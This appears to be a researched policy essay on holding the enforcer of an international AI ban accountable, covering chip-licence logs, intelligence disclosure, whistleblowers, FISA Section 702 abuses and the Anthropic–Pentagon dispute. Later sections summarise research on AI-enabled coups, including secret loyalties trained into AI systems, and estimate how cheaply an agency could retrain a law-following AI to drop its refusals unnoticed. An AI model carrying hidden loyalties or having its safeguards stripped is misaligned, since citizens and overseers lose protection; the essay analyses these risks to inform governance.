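In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, the security company that had issued it, then admitted to issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) reported in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Google demanded that Symantec log all its certificates. After further failures by Symantec, Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would stop trusting its certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

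Logs are less useful when nobody reads them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that a Croatian authority, Fina, issued without permission for one of the internet company's addresses. The first appeared in February 2024. Cloudflare runs public logs and alerts its customers to suspicious entries, but it noticed these only in September 2025, after outsiders reported them. Its alerts didn't cover numerical addresses like 1.1.1.1, and its staff couldn't keep up with the number of entries. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

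### A log of chip authorisations

A similar log could record the licences for AI chips. The chips would accept a licence only if it came with timestamps from logs in, say, three rival countries. Buterin's proposal includes an option for chips to require proof that their weekly signatures appeared on a public blockchain. Commercial chips already check digital licences. For example, Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions in some of its processors (*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025).

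Each entry would list the data centre, its chips, the key holders who signed and the rules that apply. Suppose the United States and two allies privately agreed to license 50,000 chips for a forbidden training run. The chips wouldn't start until the licence had been sent to the logs, and China could then ask why an uninspected site had received a licence.

Refusals are harder to record than licences, because a key holder can hurt a rival by doing nothing. The log should therefore include requests as well as licences, and chip owners should be able to enter their own requests. If the United States normally signed within an hour but left forty requests from Chinese ports waiting for a week during a tariff dispute, other states would notice. They couldn't tell from the delay alone whether the ports had broken a rule, so the United States should also have to give a reason for each refusal.

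Unfortunately, such a log would also show where the world's computing power is, which armed forces would not want to publish. The entries could instead contain only cryptographic fingerprints of the details. A port that had been refused a licence could prove it by revealing the details behind its own entries, but a government with a forbidden project would keep its details secret, so auditors would need the right to inspect some at random.

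Acts that the enforcer never logs are a bigger problem. Older chips that need no licence wouldn't appear in the log, and neither would chips that the enforcer had altered to accept unlogged licences. Cloudflare similarly called the discovery of its false certificates lucky, because most programs that rely on such certificates don't require them to be logged. The enforcer's other tools, such as a cyber attack on a power station, would work even if unlogged, because the target can't refuse them the way a browser refuses an unlogged certificate.

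*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes compute accounting, a partial solution for chips that inspectors have already counted. A site with 1,000 chips running all day performs 24,000 chip-hours. If its signed records cover only 18,000, the owner must explain the other 6,000.

### Auditing the enforcer's own projects

To judge whether a licensed project is harmless, somebody has to examine its code, data and results. A public log isn't enough, because much of that information is too sensitive to publish and too technical for most readers. Outside auditors would be most useful for checking the enforcer's permitted exceptions, such as training runs for safety research, which could gradually turn into a forbidden programme.

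Existing duties of this kind fall mainly on companies. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can check (GovAI, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). In September 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, but it leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives the results or can impose sanctions (Görgen, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, 2026). An audit of the enforcer's AI projects would have the same weakness if the enforcer's own government chose the auditors.

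### The case against Iraq, February 2003

On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council why his government believed Iraq was hiding banned weapons, and presented satellite photographs and intercepted telephone calls as evidence. The United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003) records that several members responded by asking for more time for inspections. MIRI's draft would require less disclosure than Powell gave, since its Protective Action Statement can leave out the evidence.

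Inspectors were already in Iraq and could check some of what Powell had said. On 14 February their head, Hans Blix, reported on eleven weeks of work, including more than 400 unannounced inspections. According to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far* (2003), the inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq hadn't accounted for many banned items, and two versions of one of its missiles could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres.

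Blix also questioned a pair of satellite images that Powell had presented as evidence that Iraq cleared forbidden munitions from a site before an inspection. He told the Council that the movements could just as easily have been routine, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Blix queries US ‘evidence’ on Iraq* (2003). In March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

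Outsiders couldn't check everything. Powell's description of mobile laboratories for biological weapons relied heavily on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, whose identity was secret. Curveball later admitted that he had made the story up.

Publication therefore exposed some of the weaknesses in the American case before the war. The United States and Britain abandoned a resolution authorising force because they could not find enough support for it. The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and Blix (2003), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, dates the start of armed action to the next day. The Council could refuse approval, but the United States was willing to fight without it, and no other member was willing to use force to prevent the war. The United States and Britain could also have vetoed any resolution condemning them.

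The duty to give reasons may even help an enforcer win support. American polls showed somewhat more backing for the Iraq war after Powell's speech. However, France, Germany and Canada stayed out of the invasion. In Britain, the official Iraq Inquiry compared ministers' public claims with the intelligence they had. A government that expects such an inquiry may be more careful, but this one reported in 2016, thirteen years after the invasion, which was too late to help Iraq.

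This case shows that a powerful state can go to war even after respected inspectors challenge its evidence. One case can't show how often publication deters governments, since some may quietly drop a plan because they know they couldn't justify it in public.

### Intelligence that states won't publish

Governments often have good reasons for keeping evidence secret. Publishing a photograph can reveal how much detail a satellite can capture, and publishing a fact known to only ten people can expose a spy. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) argues that states often want to report another state's violations but hold back to protect their sources. An international body can help if it can analyse the intelligence and act on it without revealing where it came from.

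To test this, Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence disclosures and studied all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that once the IAEA was better able to protect intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The result is plausible, but few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, and the end of the Cold War changed many other things, so the agency's secrecy may be only part of the explanation.

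Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can't withhold anything from the American or Chinese government. Suppose a French spy discovered a secret American data centre. France might report it if the body could protect the spy, but the American government would get the accusation along with any clues to its source. Scher and colleagues want the body to assure intelligence agencies that the risk to their methods is minimal, which seems impossible when the accused state sits on the Council. Evidence against a Council member should instead go to a panel that excludes that member.

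Carnegie and Carson note that confidentiality gives the states that supply intelligence some hidden leverage. A dominant enforcer would probably supply most of the intelligence, and could report a rival's violations while ignoring an ally's. It might also have a respectable excuse for silence. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken a set of rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and see more clearly how it threatens them. If every small breach of an AI ban became public, worried governments might start secret projects of their own.

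As a compromise, the enforcer could publish a fingerprint of its evidence on the day it acts and show the full file to a panel from other states. It couldn't then rewrite the file to fit whatever it found afterwards. The public would still have to trust the panel's judgement.

### Whistleblowers

If the enforcer never records an act, outsiders may depend on one of its own employees to report it. The MIRI draft protects anyone who in good faith gives a member state or the technical body credible information about a violation, including officials, contractors, suppliers and researchers. It also covers relatives and close associates who are at risk. Member states may not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison these people, and confidentiality agreements can't stop whistleblowers from reporting. Member states must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe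 transit.

Scher and colleagues point to American precedents for asylum, such as a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. They also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that this may look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

Even a small change in people's willingness to talk could matter. If each of 300 people in a secret project had a 0.05% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 14%. If protection raised each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance of exposure would be about 78%. These figures are invented, and the true chance may be far lower in a country that people can't easily leave. The enforcer could also reduce the risk by having AI systems do more of the work.

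The draft's whistleblower protections are weakest against a Council member. Mistreating a whistleblower is a violation, but the United States or China could veto a ruling against itself. The draft also requires the technical body to protect a whistleblower's identity, which conflicts with its duty to share everything with those two governments. Negotiators would need to state that protecting the whistleblower's identity takes priority.

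A country can grant asylum without a Council vote, but it has to be willing to anger the enforcer. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the United States charged him and cancelled his passport, and he sought asylum from about twenty countries. Several European governments closed their airspace to the Bolivian president's plane because they suspected that Snowden was aboard. He ended up in Russia. An American who exposed a forbidden AI project might find safety only in China, and Washington could then easily dismiss the evidence as Chinese propaganda.

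Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and a detailed account of its secret weapons programme to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, abducted him and took him back to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it hadn't broken that agreement. Experts found his evidence convincing, and Israel is still widely believed to have nuclear weapons.

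### Who could act on the information?

Google could punish Symantec because Symantec's certificates would be worth little if Chrome rejected them. No other member of the Security Council had comparable power over the United States in 2003.

Publication may help weaker states combine their leverage. The Netherlands might suspect the enforcer of running a forbidden project but be afraid to be the only country cutting off chip-making equipment. If an unexplained licence appeared in a public log, the Dutch, Taiwanese and other governments would all see it and know that the others had seen it too, which would make a joint response easier.

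They could also agree on that response in advance, for example by giving the enforcer 30 days to open the site before they withheld equipment, chips or signatures. The enforcer would then have a reason to care about what was in the log, provided it still needed those things.

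## What protects the enforcer's own citizens?

Other governments might withhold chips or signatures if the enforcer hid a data centre, because a forbidden AI project would threaten them too. They have much less reason to act if the enforcer uses its powers against its own people. Protection against that abuse has to come mostly from the country's own courts, legislatures, auditors and companies, and from officials who refuse orders.

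### Why other governments may not object

In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against even holding a debate about China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. A UN report had found that China may have committed crimes against humanity there. Cuba, Eritrea and Venezuela, which have reasons to avoid similar debates about their own human rights records, voted against the motion.

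Partners in an AI ban would have an extra reason to stay silent about the enforcer's surveillance of its own citizens. They would want its domestic agency to watch researchers closely, since any researcher might join a secret project. If China complained that an American agency was reading too many messages, it would be asking for weaker enforcement and inviting questions about its own agency.

Foreign pressure sometimes changes a country's surveillance rules, but usually to benefit foreigners. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law protected that data too weakly. American companies relied on these transfers. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes the presidential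 order that followed in 2022. The order required intelligence agencies to intercept only what was necessary and proportionate, and to treat foreigners' data much like Americans'. The Europeans had no reason to bargain over how the FBI searched Americans' messages.

### How enforcement could turn on opponents

Under MIRI's draft agreement, each country would have an agency that tracks AI researchers. If the agency kept their messages for five years in case someone joined a forbidden project, the police might ask to search those messages for leaks to newspapers. The agency could help without collecting anything new. It could also watch more people by widening its definition of dangerous research. Scher and colleagues say the agreement's research restrictions may eventually expand.

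Officials could use chip licences to put pressure on organisations. A newspaper that used 32 H100s to search leaked documents would have to keep them in a monitored facility, and an official could delay its licence during an election campaign. A guaranteed minimum of permitted computing would protect only smaller clusters.

The agency would also police publications, because a paper on better training methods could help someone break the ban. The MIRI draft also restricts research that could endanger verification. If an engineer discovered that the government's monitoring equipment was copying customers' files and wanted to publish the flaw, the agency could argue that publication would help people break the ban.

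In 1979, the US government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had used unclassified sources and wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was stifling debate. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications printed similar information. The judge sincerely feared that the article would spread nuclear weapons, which shows how hard it can be for a court to tell a real danger from an embarrassment to the government.

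### How a foreign-intelligence power reached Americans

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is probably the best-documented case of a security power aimed at foreigners that officials also used on citizens. Congress passed FISA in 1978, after a Senate committee found that the government had spied on Americans for their political views. Under that law, investigators generally had to persuade a special court that each target was a foreign power or its agent.

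After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised interception outside this system. The programme became public in 2005. In 2007 Congress passed a temporary law that allowed much of it, and in 2008 replaced this with Section 702, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts. Section 702 works as follows:

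1. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court their rules for choosing targets and handling messages.
2. The court approves the rules for up to a year. It doesn't approve individual targets.
3. The agencies choose foreigners abroad and order American phone and internet companies to hand over their communications. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025.
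4. If a target exchanges messages with an American, the agencies collect those messages too.
5. FBI agents can search their share of the collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant.

The fifth step is the controversial one, because an agent needs a court order to intercept an American's messages directly but not to search messages that the government already holds.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, argued in 2014 that Section 702 would be a poor tool for political repression. Agents can't legally target Americans, and they see only the messages Americans exchanged with foreign targets. The FBI also receives material from only about 3% of the targets. The agency in MIRI's draft wouldn't have these limits, because it would monitor its own country's researchers directly.

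### What the FBI searched for

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) dates the FBI's compliance problems to about 2016, when Justice Department lawyers noticed a sharp rise in improper searches. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practice violated Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021.

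A court opinion from April 2022, which the government published 13 months later, gave examples of improper FBI searches. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate, though only eight had foreign ties that could justify a search. Agents also looked up 133 people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder. *FBI Section 702 query violations* describes more than 20,000 improper searches connected with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The *Washington Post* put the total number of improper searches in the opinion at more than 278,000.

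Senior FBI officials blamed confusion about the rules for these searches, which affected both left-wing protesters and Trump supporters. No published evidence shows that a president ordered them. But they show that a large agency can search for thousands of politically active people without anyone at the top planning it.

The number of searches has since fallen sharply. The figures from 2022 onwards, in the official fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), count each name or other identifier once.

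| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Changes around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million, by an older method that counted repeats | The FBI stops including Section 702 messages in searches by default |
| 2022 | 119,383 (about 204,000 by the older method) | Sensitive searches need advance approval |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Repeated mistakes bring escalating penalties |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search |
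| 2025 | 7,413 | The Justice Department checks every search that the FBI reports |

The 2021 figure for the FBI's warrantless searches of US persons makes the FBI look worse than it was. *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022) notes that about 1.9 million of those searches concerned potential victims of foreign cyber attacks, and that the Justice Department found them proper.

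Agents also follow the rules more often. The fact sheet puts compliance since the 2024 law at 98.9%, which would mean about 80 improper searches in 2025. According to the inspector general, most of the recent violations were slips such as typing errors.

However, auditors can check only the searches they know about. In August 2024 the Justice Department learned that FBI agents had been using a filter that listed everyone in contact with a foreign target and let them pick out one person's messages. According to Just Security, the FBI hadn't treated this as a search, so it kept no count. Goitein (2026) testified to Congress that the number of these searches and the share that broke the rules remain unknown. The PCLOB staff thought the harm was probably small, because the agent had usually already retrieved the same messages with a broader search.

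Searches about politicians, journalists, religious leaders and their organisations have also increased. The FBI made 227 of these "sensitive" searches in 2024 and 839 in 2025, while its total number of searches rose by only a third. Some may have protected people whom foreign spies were targeting, but the public can't tell because the FBI doesn't publish the names. In a speech in the Congressional Record, a senator suggested that the FBI was pursuing President Trump's enemies, but offered no evidence from the searches themselves.

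Congress had tried to prevent this with a 2024 law that requires the FBI's deputy director to approve searches about politicians and journalists, and bars political appointees from the process. The approval rule relies on the deputy director's independence. A career agent traditionally held that job, but in March 2025 it went to Dan Bongino, a political commentator who strongly supported Trump.

### Did oversight work, or did it come too late?

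The inspector general credits oversight with exposing the FBI's violations and bringing about the reforms. Justice Department lawyers found the improper searches, the court demanded changes, and Congress made many of them permanent. Some officials worry that the rules have gone too far. They told the inspector general that agents may now avoid useful searches because of the paperwork or fear of punishment, and could miss a threat.

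Oversight was also slow. Five years passed between the first warning signs and the steep fall in searches, and the court kept approving the programme in the meantime. Most of the people whose names the FBI had searched never found out, so they couldn't sue. In February 2025 a federal district court ruled that agents generally need a warrant for such searches, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

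Both readings fit the record, so I think we can conclude only that insiders with access to the search logs could correct careless agents, given several years and a government willing to let them. Nobody has tested the system against a government that wanted to misuse it.

The watchdogs have become weaker since the reforms. In January 2025 President Trump removed three PCLOB members, leaving one, too few for the quorum the board needs to make formal decisions. The board's staff wrote its 2026 report without a quorum vote. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies when the bureau announced in March 2025 that it would merge the office into another division and eliminate the director's job. The director resigned the next month.

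The court still reviews the programme, but the public can't read its latest findings. Wyden (2026), an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wrote to other senators that a court opinion of 17 March 2026 described "serious abuses" affecting Americans. The committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat asked for its release by 15 May, but the administration refused. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the law requires the government to declassify the opinion within 180 days. That period ended in September, but the opinion was still secret in early December.

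### After the expiry date

Congress renewed Section 702 unchanged in 2012 and with amendments in 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it to 12 June but failed to agree on another extension, so the section lapsed.

Distrust of the people who would hold the power was a major reason FISA Section 702 lapsed. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to support an extension while Pulte was due to take over, according to *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension*. Even the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, told reporters, "We don't need a weaponized DNI" (McDaniel, 2026). Trump also made the extension harder to pass by tying it to an election bill.

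The lapse has not stopped the surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals stay in force until they expire, the latest on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

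In November the government asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702, saying that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under it. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took over. More than 25 civil society groups opposed adding it to the annual defence bill without a proper debate, and want a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, describes the question as unsettled in mid-November.

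The expiry date gave legislators leverage over a government they distrusted, but court approvals already in force allow the surveillance to continue for up to nine months after the deadline. The same could happen with an AI agency's powers.

### Can suppliers refuse?

A government can't read messages or license chips without help from companies. Under Section 702, a company can challenge an order before the FISA court but can't ignore it. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, says a company that stopped complying would risk heavy fines and a swift court order. Yahoo tried to resist under the temporary 2007 law and lost in 2008, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day.

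One unnamed company did win in 2022, when the FISA court ruled that it didn't fit the legal definition of a communications provider, so the government couldn't compel it to help. An appeals court agreed in 2023. In 2024 Congress widened the definition to cover almost any service provider with access to communications equipment, apart from places such as homes and restaurants. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case, and told the PCLOB that it has kept this promise, but a later government could legally drop it.

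Companies can also design products so that they have little data to hand over. If only the sender and receiver hold the keys to a message, the messaging company can't decrypt it for anyone. This protects people better than a company's promise to fight in court, although records of who contacted whom may still exist. Agencies can sometimes buy data that they have no power to demand. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2026), Wyden said the FBI's director had confirmed that the bureau was buying Americans' location data, which it would need a warrant to make companies hand over.

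### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unlike a telephone company, an AI company supplies a system that can read and judge messages. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to limit how the US military could use the model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the appeals court's opinion.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk".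 Three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk.

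The government argued that a supplier able to influence its models could interfere with military operations. This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and an army needs to know that its tools will work in a war.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It also said that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that the law requires. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three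 major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

A supplier in the United States can refuse the government and take it to court, but it may lose a lot of business while it waits for a ruling. Its refusal also protects citizens only if no competitor will do the work. Under an AI ban, the enforcer could get around a refusal by running its own copy of an existing model.

### When the work no longer needs people

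Governments have usually needed many people to carry out repression, and those people can refuse. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informers. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

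Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group no longer needs many people's help to seize or keep power. In one scenario they describe, a head of government replaces staff who are loyal to the law with AI systems that are loyal to him. In another, someone trains a secret loyalty into a system that others, perhaps including the armed forces, then use. In a third, a few people have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

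An effective ban would reduce this danger, because Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that outperforms the best human experts. This supports MIRI's reply that racing concentrates power more than a ban does. But the enforcer might secretly exempt itself, and surveillance doesn't need such advanced AI. Suppose an agency monitors 5,000 researchers who each send 100 messages a day. If a human analyst can read 500 messages a day, the agency needs 1,000 analysts, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. A few engineers could use an existing language model to sort the same messages.

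Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments agree on rules against using AI to seize power, audit systems for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the same capabilities. For an AI ban, this could mean giving a legislature's auditors their own copy of the agency's search program and access to every instruction officials give it.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

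If AI replaces officials who might have refused an illegal order, designers could try to make the AI refuse instead. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes this. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would break the law for their users when they could get away with it. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, and think the case for law-following AI is especially strong where AI exercises government power. For example, an agency's AI might record any request to search for a candidate's donors, and refuse it unless an official supplied a valid legal basis.

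An AI that checked the legal basis of every search could stop a good deal of everyday abuse. It might have blocked most of the improper FBI searches, since agents often misunderstood or ignored the rules.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide what the law is, and the government usually has a large say. For example, a secret court approved the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records before an appeals court ruled it unlawful. An AI that deferred to the secret court would have collected the records for years, but letting it refuse would have given a machine the alarming power to overrule a judge. Governments can also change the law, as Congress did after a company successfully refused to help with Section 702 surveillance.

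Law-following AI therefore protects citizens best when officials break settled law, but it offers almost no protection if a ruling party rewrites that law. Designers could reduce this problem by having the AI refuse to act on secret legal interpretations, or by requiring a judge's approval for searches about journalists and politicians. But the government might label an AI that can refuse orders a security risk, as it did with Claude.

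The agency could also retrain the system. Training takes roughly six operations per adjustable number in the model for each word fragment in the training text. Retraining a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers on 10 million fragments would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a thousandth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring starts, so inspectors looking for forbidden training runs would have no reason to notice. The safeguard would need its own protection, such as a rule that the agency's computers run only a version approved by both a court and the legislature.

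### Where courts and regulators aren't independent

All these protections depend on somebody inside the country being able to refuse the government. *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI's plan for a 20-year halt on building superintelligence, relies on national regulators that would be independent of politicians and able to stop training runs, withdraw licences and prosecute offenders. This is a poor fit for China, where regulators and courts answer to the Communist Party.

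China can still enforce rules that its leaders care about. During its 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect their factories, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Civil nuclear power is a more encouraging model because competent Chinese agencies work alongside IAEA inspectors, even though those agencies belong to Party-led ministries. An AI ban might work in China if it relied on technical skill and foreign verification instead of independent regulators. Party officials already placed inside companies could help enforce it.

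But these measures make the ban stronger without protecting Chinese citizens. A Party committee that reports a forbidden training run can also report an engineer who criticises the government. IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material, but their job does not include checking how the police treat nuclear scientists. Foreign officials who interview AI researchers under MIRI's draft might hear how the police treat them, but the researchers' own government can supervise the interviews.

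The American record shows that institutions can lose some of their independence. Even so, in 2026 Congress let a surveillance power lapse and a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon. Chinese companies and legislators have no comparable way to resist the Party.

Where no court will protect people, information about them is safest if the state never collects it. Negotiators could require hardware that can't secretly send out its owner's data, keep chip controls out of phones and home computers, and rely as far as possible on counting chips instead of watching researchers. China already has extensive surveillance, so these measures would only stop the ban from adding to it. They would also become harder to maintain as training methods improved, because once a forbidden run needed only a few dozen chips, the enforcer would have a much stronger case for watching the people who might attempt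 one.
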